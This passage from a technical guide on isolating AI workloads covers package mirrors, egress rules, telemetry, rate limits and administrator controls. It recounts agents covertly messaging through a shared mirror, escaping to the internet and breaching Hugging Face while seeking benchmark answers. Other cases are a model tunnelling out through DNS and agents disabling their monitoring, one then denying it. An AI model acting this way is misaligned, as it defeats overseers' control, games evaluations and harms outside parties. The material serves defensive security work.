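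The operator also has to decide who counts as a tenant. A company may serve thousands of customers through one account with a model provider. If the provider separates caches only by account, all those customers share one cache, so the company needs a way to mark each customer's requests. Separating caches also doesn't prevent every leak. *Mirage* notes that information can leak through the lengths of tokens in an encrypted response and through the timing of speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up the model's output.

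### The package mirror in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A shared prompt cache usually leaks small pieces of information by accident. The package mirror in OpenAI's research environment, also a shared service, let separate runs write messages to each other and could reach the internet, and the incident began with these two properties. The Stack notes that weeks earlier, on July 1, an OpenAI engineer had publicly explained why the company preferred microVMs for its sandboxes.

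The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the environment's only network access was for installing packages through the mirror. Many research workloads shared a credential for the mirror that allowed them to write files.

According to OpenAI, agents built the message store with the shared credential and the permissions they already had, so they did not need to break in. The store began in May with training tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach. Other agents soon found the first notes and added their own. The route to the internet, however, depended on flaws in the mirror's software, which had internet access to fetch packages.

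| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write their first file to the mirror |
| May 12–13 | An agent leaves the first message, and others find such notes |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message store, but they let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes the mirror unavailable |
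| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes the mirror offline, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and create a new message store |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

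OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. They treated the outage as a compromised server and made repairs on that basis.

That repair removed the shared credential, blocked the known flaws and erased the messages, but agents could still create folders on the rebuilt mirror without logging in, and a folder's name can hold a message. The mirror also kept its connection to the internet. Within three days of the rebuild, agents had recovered both functions that OpenAI needed to remove.

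The message store made each discovery available to every later run. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them through the mirror. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

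The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the mirror came from that group. An operator can reduce the incentive to look for answers elsewhere by checking that every task has a solution and that the sandbox contains the files it needs. These checks would have left fewer agents with a reason to look for a route to the internet, although they would not have closed the route itself.

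On July 13, agents stole the key that the mirror used to sign administrators' credentials. Six days later, agents from a different model searched a part of the mirror's cache that anyone could read and found the stolen key material and the program for using it. They used these to become administrators without repeating the original attack. Deleting the files would have made this harder, but the reliable fix was to replace the signing key, because other copies could exist elsewhere.

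Agents also replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. Signed packages can expose such a substitution, but blocking sandboxes from writing to the mirror gives an attacker fewer ways to attempt one.

On July 20, OpenAI went further than it had in its repair two weeks earlier. Staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and blocked sandboxes' access to the mirror before removing the mirror itself. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also removed other shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI later replaced live internet access during frontier training with a stored copy of the web.

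Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which was explaining its own conduct. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also recorded the network name of OpenAI's mirror and the outside storage account that the agents used, which supports the connection between the two companies' reports.

### Whether OpenAI needed the mirror

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that access to the mirror was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading packages and proposed the read-only location described earlier. OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxes.

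OpenAI's technical report later explained that the mirror let workloads install necessary packages without contacting public registries directly and made installation more reliable. An OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that training depends on many different resources and tools. Thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments, so the list of packages they need keeps changing.

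These are good reasons to prefer a mirror to direct internet access, but they do not explain why sandboxes could write to it or why so many runs shared one credential. A read-only copy would have kept sandboxes away from public registries and would probably have been at least as reliable. The best argument for a mirror that fetches packages on demand is that the list of packages keeps changing, and requiring a person to approve every new version would slow researchers down.

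OpenAI's later decisions partly support Keirstead. The company was able to remove the mirror from this environment, but it said in its July statement that it had accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". Keirstead's objection is most convincing for a fixed test such as ExploitGym, where the operator can find out in advance which packages the tasks need.

### No mirror, a snapshot or a live proxy

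An operator who knows exactly which packages a workload needs should usually put them in the workload's image and provide no package mirror. This suits inference servers and most fixed evaluations. It leaves no package service to attack, but the operator must build a new image to add a package.

A read-only snapshot is a better default for training and for coding agents with varied tasks. A separate job, isolated from the sandboxes, downloads and checks a large set of packages, perhaps once a week. The host then attaches the result to each sandbox as a read-only disk. The sandbox can install anything in the snapshot, but it can't leave a message there or use it to fetch a file. If the operator provides the snapshot through a server instead, the server should have no internet access and not let one run see another's requests.

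Snapshots take up space and become outdated. Tasks will also fail when a package is missing, and OpenAI's experience shows that a persistent agent may then search its environment for a workaround. The operator should give the agent a clear way to report the missing package and stop. Because the report goes outside the boundary, a short form with fields for the package's name and version is safer than free text.

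A live proxy, which fetches packages when a sandbox requests them, is reasonable for a product whose users may need any public package immediately. But it has to process requests from untrusted code while connected to the internet. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the software behind OpenAI's mirror had eight separate flaws, which its release notes credit OpenAI with reporting. The libraries inside such services can be vulnerable too. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's tests found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool in common web software, that let malicious data run an attacker's code.

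An operator who chooses a live proxy should therefore assume that an agent may take control of it, and limit the result:

- Each run has its own credential, which permits downloads only.
- The proxy refuses uploads, new folders and any other change that a sandbox requests, including requests without a credential.
- Sandboxes with different levels of trust use different proxies and caches.
- The proxy holds no credentials for other internal systems.
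- A control outside the proxy restricts which registries it can contact.

An operator can test the separation by trying to pass a harmless marker from one run to another through every service that both runs can use. The test should cover file contents, file names, folder names and error messages.

### Why encryption does not stop storage rollback

A rollback replaces current data with an older copy. Suppose an operator removes a malicious administrator from a database on Tuesday, and someone who controls the storage then puts back Monday's disk. Monday's data decrypts correctly because the operator's own software encrypted it with the same key. It also passes a check for altered data because nobody has altered it. The malicious administrator can then log in again.

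A confidential VM, whose memory the processor protects from the host, does not solve this problem by itself. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that its protection does not extend to stored data, which the host could copy, change or roll back. The virtual machine needs a record of the latest version in a place that the storage's operator can't rewind. ShieldFS, a file system that the researchers combined with Airlock, keeps such a record:

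1. Each time ShieldFS saves its data to disk, it computes a short value that represents the new state of the whole storage pool.
2. It sends this value to an external registry and waits for the registry to acknowledge it.
3. When the virtual machine next opens the pool, ShieldFS compares the disk with the latest value in the registry. An older disk does not match.

This detects a rollback but can't restore the missing data, so the operator still needs backups. Waiting for the registry slows each save, and an unavailable registry can prevent saves. Whoever runs the storage also must not control the registry, or they could roll back both.

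Such a system cannot distinguish a legitimate restore from an attack, so someone with the authority to approve restores should record the older version as the new current one. The operator should then cancel old credentials, repeat any recent deletions and reapply security updates, since the restore may have undone them. The same steps should follow when a paused sandbox resumes, because its saved state may contain credentials that were valid when it stopped.

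If each run has a separate key, a disk from an earlier run will not decrypt with the new run's key, but an older copy from the same run still will. Rollback protection is therefore most useful for state that lasts, such as permissions, cancelled credentials and security settings. A sandbox that starts from a fixed image and disappears after one session has little to roll back, so its operator can reasonably skip rollback protection and avoid the delay it adds.

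## Controlling network exits and telemetry destinations

Even with private storage, a workload can send anything it has read to any machine it can reach over the network. Operators therefore restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves the workload's environment. They usually start with default-deny egress, which blocks every connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. A blocklist is much weaker because its author has to anticipate every harmful address.

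The network itself has to block disallowed connections. In the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

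### Enforcing the rule in three places

An operator can block traffic inside the sandbox, on the host, and at the cluster's edge, where traffic leaves for other networks. The location determines what information the rule can use and which attackers it is exposed to.

| Where the rule runs | What it can distinguish | What an attacker needs in order to remove it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
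| Inside the sandbox | Individual programs | Control of the sandbox's kernel or administrator account | Anything an attacker does after taking that control |
| On the host | Individual sandboxes | Control of the host | Traffic from an attacker who has escaped to the host |
| At the cluster's edge | Hosts and proxies | Control of the firewall's management account | Traffic between sandboxes in the cluster |

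In July, OpenAI's agents gained control of the Linux machine beneath their testing environment. Rules on that machine could no longer restrain them, but a rule at the network edge would still have applied. The host still needs its own rules, because two sandboxes on one host may send traffic from the same address, so an edge firewall may be unable to give them different permissions.

Around the sandboxes and virtual machines described earlier, OpenAI now has network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Where a workload does need an outside service, several controls can handle each request in turn:

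1. A program in the sandbox asks the DNS resolver for the service's address. The resolver answers for approved names and refuses all others without forwarding the question.
2. The host drops every packet from the sandbox unless its destination is the resolver or a proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf.
3. The proxy checks the destination, the operation and the credential. If all three are acceptable, it opens its own connection to the service.
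4. The edge firewall lets traffic out only if it comes from the proxy.

If the proxy fails to start, the request fails too. Operators should test this, because some systems connect directly when their proxy is unavailable. The rules also have to cover every protocol. A common mistake is to restrict IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, and leave IPv6 open.

IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's aim of a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it." A boundary can meet that standard only if the workload cannot edit its rules. Kubernetes stores its network policies in the cluster as ordinary objects, so any account with the right role can change them. The policies also have no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces them. Anyone who holds the cloud account's credentials can change its firewall rules. The operator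 should keep the edge rules in a separate account, where no sandbox, host or cluster credential can change them.

For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic asks its partners to permit only one outside connection, to the model's API, and to keep the API keys outside the environment. Partners should verify these restrictions before every evaluation. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assignment.

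### Why a permitted domain grants every function there

Claude Cowork's leak, described earlier, went through an approved address that also accepted uploads to other customers' accounts. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, since approving a domain also approves every function available there. Most popular services offer far more functions than a workload needs:

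| Approved destination | What the workload needs | What the same approval may permit | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Send prompts | Upload files to another account | One account and one operation |
| Code-hosting site | Download a library | Publish code or post comments | Downloads from named projects |
| Cloud storage service | Read a dataset | Write to another customer's storage | One storage area, read-only |
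| Package registry | Install a package | Publish a package | Downloads only |
| Search engine | Find a page | Send any text as a query | A search index inside the boundary |

The proxy has to read a request before it can apply the narrower rules, but web traffic is normally encrypted. One solution is for the proxy to present its own certificate, which the sandbox accepts in place of the real server's. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real destination. Anthropic put a proxy of this kind in Cowork's virtual machine. It checks for the machine's own session token and blocks headers that would make the service fetch something from another site. Without the header check, a permitted service could become an indirect route to the rest of the internet, as the package mirror did at OpenAI.

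Running the proxy inside the virtual machine is a compromise. Anthropic could not do this check on its own servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program. Inside the virtual machine, the proxy can identify where a request came from, but an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel may be able to tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could in principle identify the traffic and also survive that attack.

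Decryption also makes the proxy a valuable target, because every credential and document that passes through it is readable there. Some programs accept only the real server's certificate and will stop working. If a workload needs only one or two functions, the operator can avoid general web access by writing a small relay that runs outside the sandbox, accepts requests for those functions, and adds the credential itself.

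### Following a log line to an outside vendor

An operator who removes every other connection may still want telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and traces that show what a system is doing. A metric is a repeated measurement, such as memory use, and a trace records the steps in handling one request. Engineers rarely think of telemetry as outbound traffic because they set it up themselves and want the data to arrive.

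Suppose a coding agent tries to install a package and the server refuses. The installer writes one line to its log with the command, the server's address and the refused request. In a typical system, the line then travels as follows:

1. The container runtime saves the line to a file on the host.
2. A logging program on the host reads the file and adds labels such as the customer's identifier and the sandbox's name.
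3. It sends the line to a collector, which gathers logs from many hosts. If the next connection is down, the collector saves the line to disk until it recovers.
4. The collector sends the line across the internet to a monitoring vendor, using the company's account.
5. The vendor stores and indexes the line. If it matches a rule, the vendor may also send a copy to the company's chat system or to an engineer's phone.

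The refused request may include the credential the installer used. If so, copies of that credential are now on the host, in the collector, at the vendor and perhaps in a chat channel, and deleting the sandbox won't remove them.

Credentials also reach logs through crash reports, which may record all of a program's settings. Prompts and outputs usually reach logs through traces, because engineers need the model's input to reproduce a failure. If the user has uploaded a contract, the prompt may contain all of it. Even routine fields such as file paths and host names show an outsider how the system inside the boundary is arranged.

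All of this can happen by accident, but hostile code can also write any data to a log, which the company's own systems then send out. If the sandbox can contact the vendor directly, it has the same problem as Cowork, because the vendor's address may accept logs for any customer, including an attacker who has opened an account.

Logs can also carry instructions into the company. After the February test in which Claude sent out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt on their internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent that investigates alerts could likewise pick up a malicious prompt from any log line that a sandbox can write.

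Telemetry software also tends to run on every machine, so a mistake in it can disrupt them all. In 2024, OpenAI deployed a new telemetry service that made every node in its clusters send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes API servers. The requests overwhelmed those servers and took down the control plane in most of the large clusters. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that telemetry services "have a very wide footprint". The outage was an accident, but an intruder who controlled such a service would have had the same reach.

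Business Standard reported that OpenAI's red-team agents found many flaws in the services the company had kept for metrics, logging and authentication. An operator who cuts every connection that looks optional will still keep these. Operators also tend to scrutinize them less than a web proxy, because they are there to run or monitor the system.

Authentication is harder to restrict than logging because a program that logs in has to receive an answer. An operator can run the login service inside the boundary with a local copy of the accounts it needs, so no login request has to leave. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August changes aimed to keep a supporting service from automatically providing broader network access. The collector and the login service each need their own default-deny rule.

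### Making telemetry a narrower exit

In a push design, the workload opens a connection and sends its telemetry out. In a pull design, a collector connects to the workload or its host and fetches the data. Pulling is usually safer for a sandbox because the sandbox needs no outgoing connection for telemetry, and the collector sets how often it reads and how much it accepts. However, the workload still controls most of the content, and a flaw in how the collector processes this untrusted data could let the workload's code take over the collector.

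With a collector inside the boundary, sandboxes don't need to contact the telemetry vendor directly. The collector should have no internet access and should not hold the vendor's credentials. A separate forwarder can read approved records from the collector and send them to the vendor. If hostile code takes over the collector, that code still has to get data past the forwarder's checks.

Redaction removes sensitive text from a record before it leaves. A redaction program can delete named fields, such as the one that holds a prompt, and search the rest for strings that look like credentials. This prevents many accidents, but it is a poor defence against a model that is trying to get a secret out. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that in May, an OpenAI model published a researcher's access key for GitHub, a code-hosting service, after disguising it so that a secret scanner would not recognise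 it. Leaving prompts and free text out of telemetry is more reliable than redacting them.

A fixed message format limits how much data can leave a sandbox by permitting only certain fields and values. Suppose a sandbox may report one of eight status codes and a duration in whole seconds, from 1 to 3,600. There are 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 possible messages, so each can carry log₂(28,800), or about 14.8 bits. A 100-byte credential contains 800 bits, so it would fit in one line of free text but take about 54 messages in this format. Sending them would take about 54 minutes at one message a minute, or about 54 sessions if the sandbox may send only one message per session.

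These figures assume that the forwarder controls when messages leave. If the sandbox can choose when they leave, the timing can carry more bits. The forwarder can reduce this by sending its records at regular intervals. Such short messages will frustrate engineers when a program fails for an unfamiliar reason, so the detailed logs can stay inside the boundary, where authorised staff can read them.

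A one-way link, such as the hardware data diode mentioned earlier, lets records out but allows nothing back in. An outside party can't send commands through it, and a model can't use it to exchange messages with an outside service. The link doesn't prevent leaks, because it still carries data out. The sender gets no confirmation that a record has arrived, so the system has to send important records more than once or accept some losses.

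### Which assets a rate limit protects

A rate limit caps how much data may leave per second. The time needed to remove an asset is *t* = *S* ÷ *r*, where *S* is its size and *r* is the limit. At 1 KB (1,000 bytes) a second, the results differ enormously:

| Asset | Size | Time to leave at 1 KB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | 100 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Long prompt | 8 KB | 8 seconds |
| Customer's document | 1 MB | 17 minutes |
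| Weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example | 140 GB | 4.4 years |
| Weights of a larger model | 1 TB | 32 years |

Rate limits protect weights and other very large files. They provide almost no protection for credentials, prompts or single documents, which can leave before anyone could react to an alarm. Protecting these requires other measures, such as keeping credentials out of the workload, making them expire quickly, and restricting the format of messages as well as their volume.

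The limit has to apply to all exits together. An attacker who can use 1,000 exits at 1 KB a second each can send out 1 TB in less than 12 days. RAND (2024) recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, and hardening the interfaces through which someone could copy them. Using fewer systems would also make a combined limit easier to enforce, because there would be fewer exits to count.

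An outbound bandwidth limit must allow legitimate traffic. An inference server that produces 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out about 20 KB of text a second. If an attacker could use all of that bandwidth, sending out 1 TB would take about 19 months. A server that produces video would need a far higher limit, which would protect it less. Training clusters also move weights in bulk, so their operators need to keep those transfers on internal links, separate from the limited exit.

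A limit gives people time to notice a theft, so it needs an alarm that goes off when traffic stays near the maximum. A thief may also want only part of a model or a compressed version of it. If compression reduced the 1 TB model to a quarter of its size, sending it would take eight years instead of 32.

### The DNS incident of September 20, 2026

According to DonanımHaber's summary of OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model was trying to finish an ordinary research task, which was to identify who wrote a blog post, using biographical details and clues in the text. Nobody had asked it to test the network or find a benchmark's answers.

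The model first used the provided search tool, which did not return enough information. It then tried to contact Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly, but the environment sent most web traffic to an offline cache of saved pages. After trying the cache and other search services, the model tried DNS. The resolver returned real records for some outside domains, and the model used it to exchange messages with a public chatbot, first asking for the capital of France and receiving the answer "Paris".

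The model then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the research task, and the other four were about searching the web, fetching websites and finding services that could carry more traffic over DNS. In the end, the model told the user that it could not reliably identify the author.

| Time on September 20 | Event | Minutes since the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model receives an answer from outside | 0 |
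| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* gives the same sequence. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI expected its teams to pause an affected activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If that rule covered this run, staff should have paused it by about 10:32.

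Little data left, but even a connection limited to 1 KB a second could have carried almost 10 MB in 164 minutes, enough for about 98,000 credentials of 100 bytes each. At that speed, a long delay between alert and shutdown matters much more for data small enough to fit in a message than for a terabyte of weights.

OpenAI also found gaps in its detection. Its sensor for unusual DNS activity did not cover this environment, but the system did record the queries, so investigators could reconstruct them later. They found earlier attempts to get out through DNS. Some of these had ended with a standard reply that the outside service had shut down, which the monitoring system sometimes treated as proof that the model had not reached the internet. A more cautious monitor would have flagged the attempts regardless of the reply, especially since a reply from an outside service suggests that the query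 got out.

Besides restricting domains and record types, OpenAI added more DNS detection and began testing the whole chain from alert to response. It also set out to verify that its safeguards work the same way in every training environment. Clubic reports that OpenAI abandoned training the model involved and paused training its other leading models for 11 days, until October 1.

### The argument over training without live internet

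The offline cache did not prevent the September incident, because the resolver was a separate network exit. Even so, OpenAI made offline training its general rule in October. It has built a large indexed collection of saved web content, which it calls an offline world. Engadget reports that models can still use browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, and can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". It will keep the rule until its safeguards justify broader access, but has not said what improvements would be enough.

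Anthropic had moved in the same direction two weeks earlier, when, according to Clubic, it cut internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's change applied to training instead.

Supporters of offline training can point to harm that came from ordinary browsing. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's agents uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to public image-hosting sites, and that agents used credentials they had found online to download data from a US Census Bureau system. OpenAI says most of its models' unusual activity on government websites happened during routine research tasks, and the federal agencies found no evidence that anyone had reached non-public information. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. An allowlist does little to prevent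 this kind of harm if the task requires the open web.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that he was discussing an air gap, which is a physical separation from outside networks. Adler also doubted that the security benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

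OpenAI chose a less drastic design. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, but the models can access only the offline world. This avoids most of the disruption that Adler described, because staff don't have to move to Iowa. However, it protects less than an air gap, because an intruder or a model could cross the boundary through the staff's remote connections to the cluster.

The design still has drawbacks. Someone has to keep the saved pages up to date and decide what belongs in the collection. OpenAI also wrote in August, before the September pause, that its higher security standards had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An anonymous OpenAI security engineer rejected the idea that a company could simply disconnect its models, but considered sandboxing a solvable problem.

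Models may also learn less from saved pages. A stored copy can teach a model to search and read, but a shop or booking site changes in response to what its visitors do, and a copy can only imitate that. An incomplete collection also gives a model an incentive to look for other routes, as the model did in the September run when its searches returned too little. The cache is a service that the workload can contact, so the attack tests in OpenAI's guidelines, reported by The Indian Express, apply to it too.

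For training and most evaluations, the case for an offline copy is strong. These workloads run many times, often with models whose behaviour is still uncertain, and their operators can choose tasks that fit the saved material. Adler's objection applies more strongly to a complete air gap, and to small organisations that can't afford to build a realistic copy of the web. A finished product that has to book a flight or check today's news needs live access, so its operator has to rely on narrow permissions and monitoring instead.

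### When isolation hides the workload from its defenders

Removing exits also removes many of the ways defenders observe a workload. Cowork's virtual machine shuts out customers' security software and leaves administrators with logs that they retrieve afterwards. These logs are more useful for investigating an incident than for responding to one in progress. If administrators collected them once an hour, an agent could finish its work and send the results out before anyone looked.

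Logs can also miss an attack. Anthropic notes that once malicious text from a web page or tool has misled an agent into leaking data, the log may show only a successful, authorised request. Claude Code and Cowork therefore route tool requests through proxies that can inspect what a tool returns before the model receives it. A small, fast model can do this inspection. The checks add delay and will sometimes be wrong, but Anthropic prefers them to searching the log for evidence that may never appear there.

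An operator also cannot assume that a workload will leave its own monitoring on. Clubic describes two incidents at OpenAI in early October, both during internal programming tasks. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts to the security team, and one based on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. If monitoring depends on software an agent can edit, the agent may disable the monitoring even without planning to escape.

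Operators can recover much of the lost visibility by monitoring the sandbox from outside. The host can count the sandbox's network packets, the proxy can record its requests, and the resolver can record every name the sandbox looks up. Code in the sandbox can't turn these records off unless it gains control of the component that makes them. The records contain less detail than the sandbox's own logs and usually don't identify which program made a connection. Anthropic has expanded this kind of monitoring on its hosts, and Virtualization Review reports that OpenAI is expanding its security logging.

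An operator can also compare the proxy's records with the sandbox's own log. If the proxy recorded 400 requests in the past hour and the sandbox's log lists 30, staff have good reason to stop the run and find out why.

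## Limiting administrators and the host operator

A host's administrators can alter the records it keeps, which code in a sandbox can't do. Their ordinary tools let them delete logs, open firewalls and copy weights. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account gets the same powers. The intruder may be an AI agent, as OpenAI found in July when its agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

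### Administrative routes to a running workload

| Route | What an administrator can do with it | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator role | Open a shell in any container, or start a new container with access to the host | Through Kubernetes |
| Remote shell on the host | Read a container's files and memory | Beneath the container |
| Debugging tools | Pause a program and copy its memory, including weights and prompts | Inside the container or beneath it |
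| Cloud account | Copy a machine's disk, attach the copy to another machine, or change network rules | Outside the machine |
| Hypervisor control | Pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file | Beneath the guest's kernel |
| Management chip | Restart a server, load another operating system or replace firmware | Beneath the host's operating system |

A cluster administrator works through Kubernetes, so Kubernetes' rules and logs apply until the administrator changes them. An administrator who uses a shell or debugger on the host bypasses the container, because the container's namespaces, control groups and system-call filters restrict only the processes inside it. Someone who uses the cloud account, the hypervisor or the management chip also bypasses the machine's operating system, whose logs may show only a restart, or nothing.

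The management chip, or baseboard management controller, is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own software and often its own network port. Technicians use it to repair machines remotely. Workloads should have no route to its network, and each chip needs its own password. A company that rents virtual machines never sees the chip, but the provider's staff can use it to change the host.

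### Controls on people and accounts

Operators should remove standing access first, because every later control is easier to run when fewer accounts need it. Suppose 40 administrators have permanent access to the servers that hold a model's weights. A thief could use their logins during a total of 40 × 168 = 6,720 account-hours a week. If each administrator instead gets access for two hours twice a week, the total falls to 160.

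Limits on administrators' access often fail because backup, deployment and monitoring services tend to keep permanent access. These services run at night, when nobody is there to approve a request. An administrator who has lost direct access may still be able to start a deployment job that has it, or edit the group that grants it. The operator has to trace these indirect permissions as well.

Administrators still need to repair things, so the next control grants them access for a limited time. They request access to one system and give a reason, and an access service issues a credential that expires after an hour or two. An intruder who already controls the administrator's laptop can wait for the credential to arrive. Access can also outlast the credential if a session stays open, or if someone uses the session to create another account, as OpenAI's agents did on the company's package mirror.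 The access service should close sessions when time runs out, and the operator should then check for new accounts and keys.

A few actions should need a second person's approval, such as copying weights, changing an egress rule, turning off a log or giving someone a more powerful role. The list should stay short, because people who approve requests all day stop reading them, as Anthropic saw with Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also found that its expert reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

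Two-person approval also fails if the approver sees a description of the change and the system then runs something else. The approver should see the exact command or file, and the system should run only that. If the rule only requires approval from two accounts, one intruder with two stolen passwords can satisfy it. Physical security keys make this harder because each person has to touch their own key, which a remote intruder can't do.

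Operators should also record administrators' sessions and store the records where those administrators can't change them. They also need an emergency way to get access when the approval system fails. In a common design, two people each hold part of a credential, any use of it alerts a different team, and operators replace it afterwards.

Emergency access can become an everyday shortcut if normal approval is slow. It can also depend on the system that has failed. An emergency route through the Kubernetes control plane, for example, would have been useless during OpenAI's telemetry outage. Staff should practise using emergency access a few times a year.

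### Audit logs that an administrator can't rewrite

A session recorder usually sits on a gateway between the administrator and the server, and copies the commands and output to storage that another team controls. Write-once storage suits these recordings because it prevents changes and deletions until a set date. OpenAI's training guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend it for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express, so that investigators can rely on them and nobody can edit them later, even by accident.

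Write-once storage protects only the records that reach it. An administrator who connects through the management chip may bypass the recorder, and one who stops the recorder leaves a gap in the records. A recording may also show that someone ran a script but not what the script did.

Airlock, the research design described earlier in which a second virtual machine checks an agent's file requests, has a log that addresses some of these problems. Abdollahi and colleagues call it the agent ledger. It uses hashes, short values calculated from a piece of data that change if the data changes:

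1. The ledger adds to each record a hash of the record before it, so a change to an old record no longer matches the next one.
2. Every two seconds by default, it sends a batch of records and a hash of the batch to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
3. If nothing happens, it still writes a record every ten seconds, so a reader can tell an idle agent from a broken log.
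4. When the agent opens a new encrypted web connection, the connection waits until the outside service has stored its record.

The outside copy is essential because someone who controlled the whole log could alter an old record and recalculate every hash after it. With the copy in place, even an attacker who takes over the second virtual machine can hide only the last few seconds of file accesses, DNS queries and unencrypted web requests before the takeover. Later records cannot be trusted, because the attacker controls the program that writes them.

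Waiting for the outside service added 259 milliseconds to each new connection. The researchers' test tasks opened an average of 14.6 connections, so each task took about 3.8 seconds longer. An operator could apply the same rule to administrators by refusing to open a session until the outside service has recorded its start. Whoever runs that service should not report to the administrators whose sessions it records.

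### What Anthropic says it changed

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. It had also retired some older shared services, and its internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Automated reviewers check changes to infrastructure code before staff merge them.

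Most of this work came before the July incidents. It began in early April, when Anthropic's security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The team cited, among other reasons, the value of the Mythos model to well-resourced attackers and the number of autonomous agents working inside the company. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. In August, the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

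Anthropic included automated accounts, which many access reviews miss. But it did not say how many accounts lost or kept access, and it did not mention two-person approval or emergency access. OpenAI was similarly brief in August when it reported reducing standing privileges. Outsiders can't judge from either statement how many people could still copy a model.

### Removing the operator with a confidential VM

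Even with these controls, the host's operator remains part of the workload's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A company that rents its machines can't enforce two-person approval on the provider's staff, but it can use a processor that prevents the host from accessing the workload's memory.

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a provider's GPUs without letting the provider read the weights. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the decryption key in a key service of its own. The machine then has to earn the key:

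1. The host starts a confidential VM. The processor calculates a hash of the initial software, called a measurement, and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never receives.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It agrees on session keys with the virtual machine, and both sides encrypt the commands and data that they exchange.
3. The key service sends the virtual machine a random number.
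4. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and a public key belonging to the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
5. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects. The random number shows that the reports are new.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it.

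Steps 3 to 5 are attestation, which uses signed evidence from hardware to establish which software that hardware loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the hardware for Intel's version of a confidential VM, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture.

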